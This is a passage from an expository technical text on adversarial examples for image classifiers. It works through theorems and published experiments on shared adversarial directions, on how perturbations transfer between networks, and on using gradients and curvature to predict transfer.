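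The result also holds for open regions, which include none of their boundary, but it can fail for a region that includes only part of its boundary. For example, the set of all points strictly above a horizontal line, together with one point on the line, is convex. If $x_-$ is that one point and $x_+$ is another point on the line, the direction $v$ is horizontal, and moving horizontally from any point above the line never leaves the region. Charles and colleagues instead require the classifier to be continuous, but a continuous function on the whole space that takes only two values must be constant, so they can't have intended that condition.

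Their printed proof also needs a repair. They describe the convex region as an intersection of half-spaces $\langle w_i, x\rangle + b_i \leq 0$ and claim that $\langle w_i, v\rangle$ is positive for every one of them. The vertical strip $|x_1| \leq \tfrac12$ from the previous section is a counterexample. With $x_- = (0,-1)$ and $x_+ = (1,1)$, the vector $v = x_+ - x_- = (1,2)$ gives a product of $1$ for the right-hand wall and $-1$ for the left-hand one. But the proof needs only one wall with a positive product. Since $x_+$ lies outside the region, it violates at least one of the inequalities, while $x_-$ satisfies all of them. For that wall $\langle w_i, v\rangle$ must be positive, so every path along $v$ eventually crosses it and leaves the region. The path can't re-enter, because a straight line meets a convex region in a single unbroken stretch.

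Charles and colleagues also give a version for regions that aren't convex but fit inside a convex set. This version is correct if $x_+$ lies outside the convex set, but their statement omits that condition. Without it, the convex set could be the whole plane, and the statement would imply that the $+1$ class of the strip network has a shared direction, which it doesn't.

### Which networks have a convex region

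The main application is to two-layer ReLU networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i \max(0,\, \langle w_i, x\rangle + b_i), \qquad v_i \geq 0,$$

that give the label $+1$ when $f(x)$ exceeds a fixed threshold. Each term is a convex function of $x$, so its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex too. If $f$ is below the threshold at two points, it is therefore below it everywhere between them, which makes the region for $-1$ convex. One vector $x_+ - x_-$ thus fools every such network that fits the training data, at every $-1$ point, whatever the number of hidden units.

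Requiring the output weights to be non-negative is a severe restriction. A negative $v_i$ makes its term concave, so the sum may not be convex. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this restriction, and networks that satisfy it can't fit some simple data, such as two clumps of $-1$ points with $+1$ points between them on a straight line. In deeper networks, non-negative weights in every layer after the first also keep $f$ convex.

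The theorem does not cover the $+1$ class, whose region is usually not convex. Even the strip network, which has only two hidden units with output weights of 1, has no single direction that fools it at both of its $+1$ training points. If a network instead gives the label $+1$ only when all its hidden units are active, the roles of the classes are reversed. Its $+1$ region is then an intersection of half-spaces, and the direction $x_- - x_+$ fools it at every $+1$ point.

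The step can be as long as the distance between two training examples, or longer, because some $-1$ points may lie deeper inside the region than $x_-$. In the published version of their paper, Charles and colleagues describe limiting the perturbation's size as a natural extension.

### Why the max-margin direction can miss a ReLU network

Each side of a flat classifier's boundary is a half-space, which is convex. The vector $x_+ - x_-$ therefore fools flat classifiers at every $-1$ point, just as it fools the ReLU networks with non-negative output weights. The max-margin direction also fools every flat classifier, but it can fail on a ReLU network, as it did on the strip.

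The difference comes from the averages $p$ and $q$. From a $-1$ point, the max-margin direction is the direction from $q$ to $p$. A convex $-1$ region that contains all the $-1$ training points must contain their average $q$. It can also contain $p$, because $p$ is an average of $+1$ points and the $+1$ region need not be convex. In the strip example, $p$ is $(0,1)$, which is halfway between the two $+1$ training points and in the middle of the $-1$ region, and the path from $(0,-1)$ towards $p$ never leaves the strip. A flat classifier labels every average of $+1$ points as $+1$, so the path towards $p$ must leave its $-1$ region.

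The max-margin direction does carry over when only one $+1$ training point has positive weight in the formula for $w^*$. In that case $p$ is that training point. Every ReLU network in the family labels $p$ correctly, so $p$ lies outside the $-1$ region, and the ray argument applies with $q$ in place of $x_-$.

### Trained networks on clustered data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, allow output weights of either sign and any number of hidden units, but they make strong assumptions about the data and training. Their data consist of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, where $k$ must be well below $d$. Each cluster has a single label $y_j$ and a centre $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$. The centres are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the points scatter around them with Gaussian noise.

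Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. An earlier theorem by Lyu and Li, and by Ji and Telgarsky, describes where this leads. Once a two-layer ReLU network labels all $n$ training points correctly with an average loss below $1/n$, the direction of its full vector of weights $\theta$ converges to a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for the problem

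$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

Frei and colleagues analyse every network that satisfies those conditions, so they don't need to follow the training itself. With high probability over the choice of training set, moving a new point $x$ with label $y$ to $x - y\eta u$ changes the network's output label for nearly all new points, where

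$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j \mu_j$$

and $\eta$ is a suitable positive number. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, the length of the step is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$.

So this theorem gives one direction for many points, with its sign flipped between the classes. The direction depends on the cluster centres and their labels, and it works on every network that gradient flow can approach. The theorem also bounds the size of the step, and this bound shrinks relative to the distance between clusters as the number of clusters grows.

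In a noise-free example with 10,000 dimensions and 16 exactly perpendicular centres, eight per class, the centres are about 141 apart. The flat classifier with weights $u/d$ has a score of 1 or $-1$ at each centre, and a step of length 25 along $u$ or $-u$, depending on the class, brings the score to zero. The step is short because every cluster contributes to the weights, so the effects of small shifts along all 16 centres add up.

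Frei and colleagues build a robust network for the same data, with one hidden unit per cluster. Unit $j$ has weights $4\mu_j/d$, bias $-2$ and output weight $y_j$. At a cluster's centre, that cluster's unit outputs 2 and the other fifteen output zero. A step of length $s$ changes the input to any unit by at most $0.04s$, so no step shorter than 50 can change the label. A step along $u$ also changes this network's label, but only at length 200. An attacker limited to a step of length 30 would therefore fool the flat classifier at every centre and the robust network at none, even though $u$ is an adversarial direction for both.

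Gradient flow finds networks that, much like the flat classifier, respond to all the cluster directions at once. It does not find the robust network. In this example $u$ is also the max-margin direction for the centres, so the direction that fools flat classifiers also fools these ReLU networks. This is due to how training shapes the networks, since the robust network would also be accurate.

### How much depends on the training

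The theorem describes a limit that training approaches but never reaches, and the approach can be very slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network with two hidden units and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line. Ordinary gradient descent moves the boundary towards the midpoint, which is the most robust position. But for almost all starting weights, its distance from the midpoint shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. The limit in this small problem is robust, unlike the limit for clustered data, but the slow convergence shows that a theorem about the end of training may not describe a network that someone has actually trained.

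In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a result about finite training on clustered data. They consider exactly perpendicular centres and train only the first layer, starting from very small weights. Gradient descent soon brings the weights of every hidden unit on the $+1$ side close to the same multiple of the sum of the $+1$ centres, and likewise for the $-1$ side. Such a network loses nearly all its accuracy under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, including a step along $u$. In the example with 16 clusters, the idealised version of this network fails at each centre after a step of 25, as the flat classifier does. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, though Li, Pan and colleagues say this may be more than necessary.

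Training with more detailed labels removes the weakness. Li and colleagues prove that when the network is trained to predict the cluster, and its answer is converted to $+1$ or $-1$ only afterwards, each hidden unit aligns with a single centre. Changing the label then takes a step of order $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible robustness for these data. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because another network can predict the clusters correctly and still be fragile. The result also depends on gradient descent, which finds the robust network in this setting.

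Experiments in 2024 tested the idea on images by sorting CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and MNIST into odd and even digits. ResNet-18 networks trained on all ten labels kept more of their two-group accuracy under attack than networks trained on two labels. That agrees with the theory, though it doesn't show that averaging is the cause in a deep network. Another experiment gives more direct evidence. It replaced the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network with a two-layer ReLU network and trained only the two new layers. With two labels, the new weights correlated about equally with the averages of all five classes in their group, while with ten labels each set of weights matched mainly one class.

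The activation function also matters. Smorodinsky and colleagues describe a theorem by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data when the hidden units use a polynomial version of the ReLU. Clustered data alone therefore don't guarantee the shared short step, which also depends on the network, the training method and the labels.

### A different perturbation at each point

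Another kind of theorem makes no assumption about the classifier's shape or how anyone trained it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function $g$ generates the images from a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers $z$. Suppose that moving $z$ by a distance $r$ moves the image $g(z)$ by at most $Lr$. If no class takes up more than half of the images, the share of images that lie within a distance $\eta$ of a change of label is at least

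$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$, this is about 83% for any classifier. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a set grows as it expands to include every point within a given distance of it. Among sets with the same Gaussian probability, half-spaces grow most slowly. But expanding even a half-space with probability one half by a distance of 2 raises its probability to about 98%, so points far from every boundary are rare.

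For two classifiers $f$ and $h$ that disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the images, the theorem on transfer guarantees this share minus $2\delta$. It also assumes that $f$ gives no label to more than a fraction $\tfrac12 - \delta$ of the images. With $\eta = 2L$ and $\delta = 0.02$, at least 79% of images have a perturbation of length at most $2L$ that changes both labels. To prove the theorem, Fawzi and colleagues take the set of $z$ that neither classifier labels $i$. This set has probability at least one half, so most of the images that both classifiers label $i$ have a neighbour in it. The perturbation is the difference between the image and that neighbour.

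This yields a different perturbation at each point. The neighbour depends on the image and on both classifiers, and nothing in the proof makes the difference between image and neighbour point in the same direction for every image. Fawzi and colleagues write that adversaries could in principle use "a single, classifier-agnostic, perturbation", but the theorem only guarantees a perturbation that someone who knows both classifiers could choose. It also doesn't guarantee that either classifier makes an error, since the inequality applies even to a classifier that never makes a mistake. The neighbour is another image from the same source and may really belong to a different class, in which case both classifiers are right to change their answer.

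The guaranteed distances are also much larger than the ones attackers need. For CIFAR-10, with a generator that takes 100 numbers, the 2018 calculation implied that a quarter of images had a label change within 10% of the image's length as a vector. For an ordinary VGG network, the measured distance for a quarter of images was 0.023%, more than 400 times smaller. It was still only 0.48% when the perturbed image had to be one that the generator could produce. Smooth, high-dimensional data limit how robust a classifier can be, but these networks were far less robust than that limit allows, so the theorem explains little of their fragility.

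Networks can even be fragile at almost every point without sharing adversarial directions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) analyzes untrained networks with random Gaussian weights. If the depth is fixed and the layers are wide enough, then at any given non-zero input, a step along the network's gradient or directly against it very probably flips the sign of the output. The step's length, relative to the input's, is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Such a short step is enough because the network is nearly linear in a large ball around the input and its gradient there is large. But the gradient points in a random direction, so the gradients of two independently drawn networks are almost perpendicular when $d$ is large.

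## Can two accurate networks be fragile in entirely different directions?

We would not expect two random networks to have the same weaknesses, but networks trained for the same task might, because they all have to fit the same data. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues asked whether fitting the same data is enough to make perturbations transfer. They hypothesized that if two models are both accurate on a task and both easy to fool, perturbations made for one will fool the other.

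If this hypothesis were true, keeping a network's weights secret would give little protection, because an attacker could train any accurate, fragile network for the same task and use its perturbations instead. An effective defence would have to withstand even an attacker who knows the weights. Tramèr and colleagues found conditions under which a form of the hypothesis holds, and a dataset on which it fails.

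### Shifting inputs from one class average towards the other

Take two equally common classes, and let $\delta$ be half the difference between their averages:

$$\delta = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=-1]\big).$$

For handwritten 3s and 7s, this is the average 3 minus the average 7, divided by two. The argument about weighted averages in the previous section shows that $\delta$ gives an adversarial direction for every flat classifier that fits the data. The average length of the step is also the same for all of these classifiers. If $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$ makes no errors, then $b$ cancels between the classes and

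$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] = \langle w, \delta\rangle.$$

A step of length $\epsilon$ along $-y\delta$ lowers $yf(x)$ by $\epsilon\langle w, \delta\rangle/\|\delta\|$. On average, an input therefore needs a step of length $\|\delta\|$ to reach the boundary, whatever $w$ is.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves a related bound that allows for classification errors. When classes are equally common, the average distance from an input to a flat boundary is at most $\|\delta\|$ plus a term proportional to the error rate. Photographs of one kind of object vary so much that class averages often lie close together. When they do, every accurate classifier with a flat boundary is fragile.

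Tramèr and colleagues extended this to classifiers of the form $f(x) = \langle w, \phi(x)\rangle + b$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns an input into a new list of numbers and the classifier is linear in those numbers. In a neural network, $\phi$ is all the layers before the last. In a quadratic classifier, $\phi(x)$ lists the pixels and all products of two pixels.

Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages of $\phi(x)$, and let $\Delta$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$. Now shift the input by $r = -\epsilon y\,\delta/\|\delta\|$ and split the resulting change in the features into two parts:

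$$\phi(x + r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp},$$

where $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ is perpendicular to $\delta_\phi$ and has the same length. If $\phi$ roughly preserves the shift, $\alpha$ is large and $\beta$ is small. The shift fools $f$ on at least some inputs if $\Delta$ is much larger than the error rate and

$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \geq 1 + \frac{\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|.$$

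The 1 is there because a shift of $-y\delta_\phi$ in the features brings the average of $yf$ down to zero, just as in the flat case. The other term covers the worst case, in which the sideways part of the change pushes the score back up. If the average of $yf$ is below zero after the shift, $f$ must be wrong somewhere, but the theorem doesn't establish how often.

The published condition mistakenly has $1-\Delta$ in place of $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. A unit vector whose component along $\delta_\phi$ is $\Delta$ can have a perpendicular component as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. For $\Delta = 0.51$, the factor in front of $\mathbb{E}|\beta|$ should be 1.69, but the published formula gives 0.96.

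### The test on 3s and 7s

Tramèr and colleagues tried the shift, with a Euclidean length of 4, on four classifiers that separate 3s from 7s in MNIST. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a shift of that length would change each pixel by a seventh of the brightness range. The digits stay easy to read, though some images show a faint trace of the other digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy after the shift | Meets the published condition |
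|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the shift makes three of the classifiers no better than guessing. The convolutional network does much better, but it still gets 24% of the shifted digits wrong, even though the theorem doesn't apply to it. The error in the formula doesn't affect the linear classifier, because it has no sideways part. The quadratic classifier and the fully connected network might not meet the corrected condition, but that wouldn't change their measured accuracies.

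The shift also works outside this small task. On all ten digits, Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel by 0.3, up or down according to the difference between two class averages. Accuracy fell to between 2% for a linear classifier and 66% for a convolutional network. On DREBIN, a collection of harmless and malicious Android apps, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features cut accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear classifier and 72% for a neural network.

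They conclude that any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for 3s and 7s will exhibit transfer. That is somewhat too strong, because the theorem would not cover a quadratic classifier with a small enough $\Delta$. The hypothesis also concerns perturbations that an attacker computes from one of the models, whereas this shift comes from the data alone. For the linear classifier, the angle between $w$ and $\delta$ was about 57°, so the attacker's best direction was quite different from the shift. The test does show that very different classifiers can share a weakness.

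### Two classifiers that use different evidence

Giving two models different inputs is an easy way to prevent transfer. If one model receives only the left half of each image and the other only the right half, a perturbation made for one changes none of the pixels the other receives. Tramèr and colleagues mention this case as a thought experiment, then ask the harder question of whether transfer can fail between models that receive the same pixels.

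The 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues has an example that comes close, and it is small enough to check by hand. Each image has four pixels, with $x_1, x_2$ in the left column and $x_3, x_4$ in the right. Images labelled $+1$ contain a vertical line and images labelled $-1$ a horizontal one. The line is brighter than the background by 1. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical images and darker by $a$ in the horizontal ones. Two classifiers get every image right:

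$$\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2), \qquad \mathrm{sign}\big((x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)\big).$$

The linear classifier on the left measures total brightness, and the quadratic one on the right detects the orientation of the line. Darkening all four pixels by slightly more than $a$ fools the linear classifier on a vertical image. The same change never fools the quadratic classifier, because it leaves both differences in the quadratic formula unchanged. If the vertical line is on the left of the image, lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_4$, each by slightly more than ½, fools the quadratic classifier. The linear classifier still gives the right answer because the total brightness stays the same.

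Each model's perturbation therefore fails to fool the other. But the quadratic classifier isn't fragile, because the step that fools it has length 0.71 and visibly changes the line. The hypothesis only covers pairs in which both models are easy to fool, so this example doesn't contradict it.

### Two pixels in the middle of a digit

Tramèr and colleagues trained linear and quadratic classifiers on images of 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate on the ordinary digits, and gradient perturbations of length 4 transferred between them at a rate above 60%. They then let pixels take negative values and changed two pixels near the centre of every image. These two pixels are both positive or both negative in a 7, and have opposite signs in a 3.

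A linear classifier can't use this clue. Suppose the pixels are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each equal to $a$ or $-a$. They contribute $w_1p_1 + w_2p_2$ to a linear score. The two patterns found in 7s make exactly opposite contributions, and so do the two found in 3s. If the patterns are equally common, the pixels favour neither digit on average, whatever the weights, so the classifier has to rely on the shape of the digit.

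One of the quadratic classifier's features is the product $p_1p_2$. This product is positive for every 7 and negative for every 3, so its sign predicts the label perfectly.

Both classifiers remain fragile after training on the altered digits. The usual gradient step, which changes the shape of the digit slightly, fools the linear classifier but not the quadratic one. To fool the quadratic classifier, an attacker changes the sign of one central pixel, which leaves the linear classifier's answer as it was. (Tramèr and colleagues write of flipping the sign of the two pixels, but flipping both would leave the product unchanged.)

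An attacker can still fool both classifiers by making both changes at once, but this takes a longer step than fooling either one alone, as it did with the strip network and the flat classifier.

The theorem doesn't apply to this example because the feature map doesn't preserve the shift. When the sign patterns are equally common, each central pixel averages zero in both classes. The class-average shift therefore doesn't change those two pixels or their product $p_1p_2$, even though the product accounts for much of $\delta_\phi$.

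One such dataset refutes the hypothesis as a general rule, so transfer doesn't follow from accuracy and fragility alone. But Tramèr and colleagues had to add the clue to the data themselves, and they left open whether any real dataset contains something similar.

### Perturbations designed not to transfer

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a way to perturb ordinary photographs so that they fool one network and almost no others. It appeared in the online journal *Distill* as part of a discussion of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). That paper argued that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on the same data would learn similar patterns, which would explain why a perturbation that fools one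 network can also fool another.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, called $f$ here, on CIFAR-10, along with ten more ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights. Ordinary projected gradient descent changes an image so as to lower the loss of $f$ for a chosen wrong label $y_t$. Nakkiran's version lowers

$$L(f, x, y_t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The added term penalises any change that makes the ten other networks less sure of the correct answer. The search therefore looks for a weakness that $f$ has and the others lack.

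With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the ordinary method made $f$ give the chosen label on 99.6% of images, and Nakkiran's method did so on 98.6%. A newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search gave the chosen label for 52.1% of the ordinary perturbations and 0.8% of Nakkiran's. With an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, the transfer rates were 82.5% for the ordinary method and 1.7% for Nakkiran's. These transfer rates don't count other wrong labels, so they may understate how often the new network made a mistake.

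In one respect, this is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the altered digits are, because the networks share a design, a training method and an unaltered set of photographs, yet each has weaknesses that the others don't. It doesn't show that two networks can be fragile in *entirely* different directions, because these networks also have weaknesses in common, and an attacker who isn't trying to avoid those will often find them.

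Nakkiran also repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues to test whether a new network could learn anything from the perturbations. The method is to perturb each training image until $f$ gives it the next label in the list, then train a new network on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. If the new network learns from the perturbations, it should do well on ordinary test images with their true labels, whereas learning from the visible objects should lead it to give those images the next label. With ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, it gave the true label for 23.7% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing. With Nakkiran's, it gave the true label for 2.5% and the next label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible objects.

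In a further experiment, Nakkiran removed every useful but fragile pattern from the data. Each image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, could be made to change its answer on almost every test image by a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The fragility came from fitting the mislabelled images, and two networks trained on different samples would have different mislabelled images to fit. Nakkiran didn't measure transfer here, so it is only a guess that the two networks' weak directions would differ too.

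### The reply

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They wrote that they had only meant to claim that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the "bugs" from a network would not make it robust. A footnote in the final version of their original paper cites Nakkiran's examples as ones that don't exploit non-robust features.

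They also took the result as support for their account of transfer, in which perturbations that carry no useful pattern should fail on other networks, as Nakkiran's do. This is a fair reading, but the experiment can't fully separate whether a pattern is useful from whether networks share it, because the search suppressed any change that affected the other ten networks. That would remove shared patterns whether or not they were useful.

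Nakkiran still disagreed with Engstrom and colleagues on one point. He suggested that ordinary perturbations pick up useful patterns as a side effect. For example, turning a dog into a plane makes the picture bluer because planes usually appear against the sky. Engstrom and colleagues answered that if this effect were small, a network trained on the relabelled images would learn mainly from the visible objects, and theirs had learned more from the perturbations. Nakkiran's results for ordinary perturbations were mixed. With the ℓ2 limit, the new network gave the true label more often than the shifted one (33.2% against 27.3%), as Engstrom and colleagues would expect. With the ℓ∞ limit, it gave the true label less often (23.7% against 40.4%).

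### How common separate weaknesses are

Nakkiran had to search for perturbations that don't transfer. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an ordinary attack produces them. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the perturbed images on four copies trained from different random starts. For each perturbation that fooled the original network, they measured how far the copies' average prediction moved. A score of 0 means it didn't move, and 1 means it moved as much as the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. They call perturbations that score near 0 adversarial bugs.

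| ℓ∞ limit | Share of successful perturbations below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% |

At 8/255, the limit in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment, an ordinary attack almost never produces a perturbation that leaves the copies unmoved, but at 1/255 about half of the successful perturbations do. The cutoff of 0.05 is arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.01 reduces the figure for 1/255 to 23.1%, and raising it to 0.10 increases the figure to 64.3%.

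The high figures at small limits may also arise because a very short step, like the minimal perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues, stops before it reaches the copies' boundaries. The measure doesn't distinguish this from a weakness specific to one network.

Some of Crawford and colleagues' other results suggest two kinds of weakness. They repeated Nakkiran's construction with a limit of 16/255, then applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to the perturbed images. Ordinary perturbations kept their chosen label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the non-transferring ones, where the attacked network usually went back to the correct answer. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. This method cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%, but it did not change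 the average size of the perturbation needed to move the features that the networks share.

Training can also make networks fragile in different directions. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained three small ResNets together on CIFAR-10. Suppose the training images include a cat and a ship. The method alters the cat image slightly until a hidden layer of one network responds as it does to the ship, then trains the other two networks to label the altered image "cat". Each network is used in turn as the source, so all three are trained not to share one another's weaknesses. Afterwards, 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one network fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for an earlier method with the same aim. The networks' combined accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of ordinary training, but each network was still easy to fool individually.

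This is the closest result to a yes for unaltered photographs. Natural images contain enough different clues for several networks to be accurate while sharing very few weaknesses, at least for perturbations up to about 8/255, the limit Yang and colleagues used for this measurement. Larger perturbations made on separate networks still fooled the three networks together.

It is less clear whether ordinary training ever produces this result by itself. Transfer can be low even when nobody tries to prevent it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports poor transfer between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, even when the architecture was the same. Among the 60 detectors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, perturbations made with AutoAttack fooled the detector they targeted more than 99% of the time, but fooled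 another detector only 7.21% of the time on average.

The same experiment shows why a low average success rate is weak evidence of safety. When the researchers counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation from any of the other 59 detectors worked, the average rose to 91.9%. A rate that high requires little overlap between any two detectors. If each of the 59 fooled the target on its own random 7.21% of the images, together they would fool it on about 99%. A detector can therefore share few weaknesses with any one of the others and still be fooled on most images by an attacker who has them all and can try a perturbation from each.

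## Can gradients tell whether a perturbation will fool a second network?

A researcher who has both networks can compute each one's gradient at an input and use the two gradients to predict whether a perturbation will transfer. An attacker usually can't, because the target's weights are secret. The prediction assumes that both decision boundaries are flat over the length of the perturbation. It works well for simple classifiers. For deep networks, it explains some differences between average transfer rates but is little use for individual images.

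### Two distances and an angle

Let $s_B(x)$ be the score that network B gives the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so B is right when $s_B(x)$ is positive. If $g_B$ is the gradient of $s_B$ at $x$, then for a small step $\delta$

$$s_B(x+\delta) \approx s_B(x) + \langle g_B, \delta\rangle.$$

If this were exact, B's boundary would be a flat surface perpendicular to $g_B$, at a distance $d_B = s_B(x)/\|g_B\|$ from the input. Define $g_A$ and $d_A$ in the same way for the source network A, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $g_A$ and $g_B$. The quickest way to A's boundary is along $-g_A$. A step of length $\epsilon$ in that direction lowers $s_B$ by $\epsilon\|g_B\|\cos\theta$, so it fools

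$$\text{A when } \epsilon > d_A, \qquad \text{B when } \epsilon\cos\theta > d_B.$$

Suppose $d_A = 0.5$, $d_B = 0.6$ and $\cos\theta = 0.3$. A step just over 0.5 fools A but moves only about 0.15 toward B's boundary, which is 0.6 away. To fool B, an attacker must go a distance of 2 in the same direction, four times as far as for A. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.1, the distance rises to 6.

A cosine of 0.1 is well above chance. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.014. At that cosine, the step would have to be about 42 long, and half the time it would lead away from B's boundary. For comparison, no two valid images are more than about 55 apart. Small cosines matter in practice because Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are close to perpendicular.

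A short step can fool both networks even when the cosine is small. With $\cos\theta = 0.3$, the shortest step that fools both has length 0.69, only slightly more than fooling B alone takes. But finding that step requires knowing $g_B$.

The test also explains why perturbations can transfer from one network to another but not back. With two flat boundaries, this happens only when step length is limited. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the distances to the two boundaries differ. A step towards B's boundary along $-g_B$ fools A once it is longer than $0.5/0.3 \approx 1.67$, while a step along $-g_A$ must be longer than 2 to fool B. If steps are limited to a length of 1.8, perturbations at this input transfer from B to A but not from A to B.

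A minimal perturbation has length $d_A$, so it fools B only if $d_A\cos\theta > d_B$. With a cosine of 0.3, B's boundary would have to be less than 0.3 times as far away as A's. That is why Szegedy and colleagues' minimal perturbations rarely transferred and their longer ones transferred more often.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports the same pattern in a very different setting. The experiment used 50 trained copies of flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain, and six convolutional networks trained on the same task. A perturbation succeeded if it made a network report roughly the opposite direction of motion. With steps scaled to the minimum that fooled each source, the transfer rate was 15% between copies of flyvis and 29% between convolutional networks of the same size. With one fixed limit on step length for every source, the ranking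 reversed, with rates of 61% between copies of flyvis and 50% between the convolutional networks.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the step uses only the signs of $g_A$, so its effect on B depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with each pixel weighted by the size of B's gradient there. The cosine does not quite measure this. If the gradients agree on 65% of that weight, the step lowers $s_B$ by 30% of what the best step against B would achieve, because the other 35% raises $s_B$.

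### What curvature changes

The next term in the expansion allows for a curved boundary. Let $u = -g_A/\|g_A\|$ be the direction of the step and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $s_B$ at $x$. Then

$$\frac{s_B(x+\epsilon u)}{\|g_B\|} \approx d_B - \epsilon\cos\theta - \tfrac12\kappa\epsilon^2, \qquad \kappa = -\frac{u^\top H u}{\|g_B\|},$$

and the step fools B when $\epsilon\cos\theta + \tfrac12\kappa\epsilon^2 > d_B$. When the cosine is small, the step runs almost parallel to B's boundary, and $\kappa$ is roughly the boundary's curvature in that direction. It is positive where the boundary bends towards the input.

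The effect can be large in either direction. With $d_B = 0.6$ as before, the formula gives these lengths:

| $\cos\theta$ | $\kappa$ | Step needed to fool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | 2.54 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | no length works |
| 0 | 0 | no length works |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.76 |

A slight bend away from the input can therefore prevent transfer that the flat test predicts. A bend towards the input can produce transfer even when the gradients are perpendicular or point slightly apart. Neither case is unusual, since Paiton and colleagues measured curvature of both signs.

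The curvature term is larger than the linear one once $\epsilon$ exceeds $2\cos\theta/\kappa$. For $\kappa = 0.5$, that happens at a length of 1.2 when the cosine is 0.3, and at 0.4 when the cosine is 0.1. The flat test is therefore least reliable for poorly aligned networks, where people most want a prediction.

Dhawan also measured the gradients and found an average cosine of 0.14 among the copies of flyvis and −0.08 among convolutional networks of the same size. Half of the convolutional networks' perturbations still transferred at the fixed limit, although the negative cosine would suggest that a typical step leads away from the second network's boundary. Curvature is one possible reason. Another is that the attack recomputed the gradient at each of its 60 steps, so its final direction need not resemble the gradient at the clean input.

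### Gradients that jump

Inside each linear piece of a ReLU network, $H$ is zero and the flat test is exact. But the gradient can jump at the edge of a piece, and no measurement at $x$ can predict the jump.

An example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose A's boundary is a fine sawtooth that stays within 0.01 of a horizontal line, with every edge sloping at 45°, and B's boundary is its mirror image in that line. In formulas,

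$$s_A(x) = x_2 - z(x_1), \qquad s_B(x) = x_2 + z(x_1),$$

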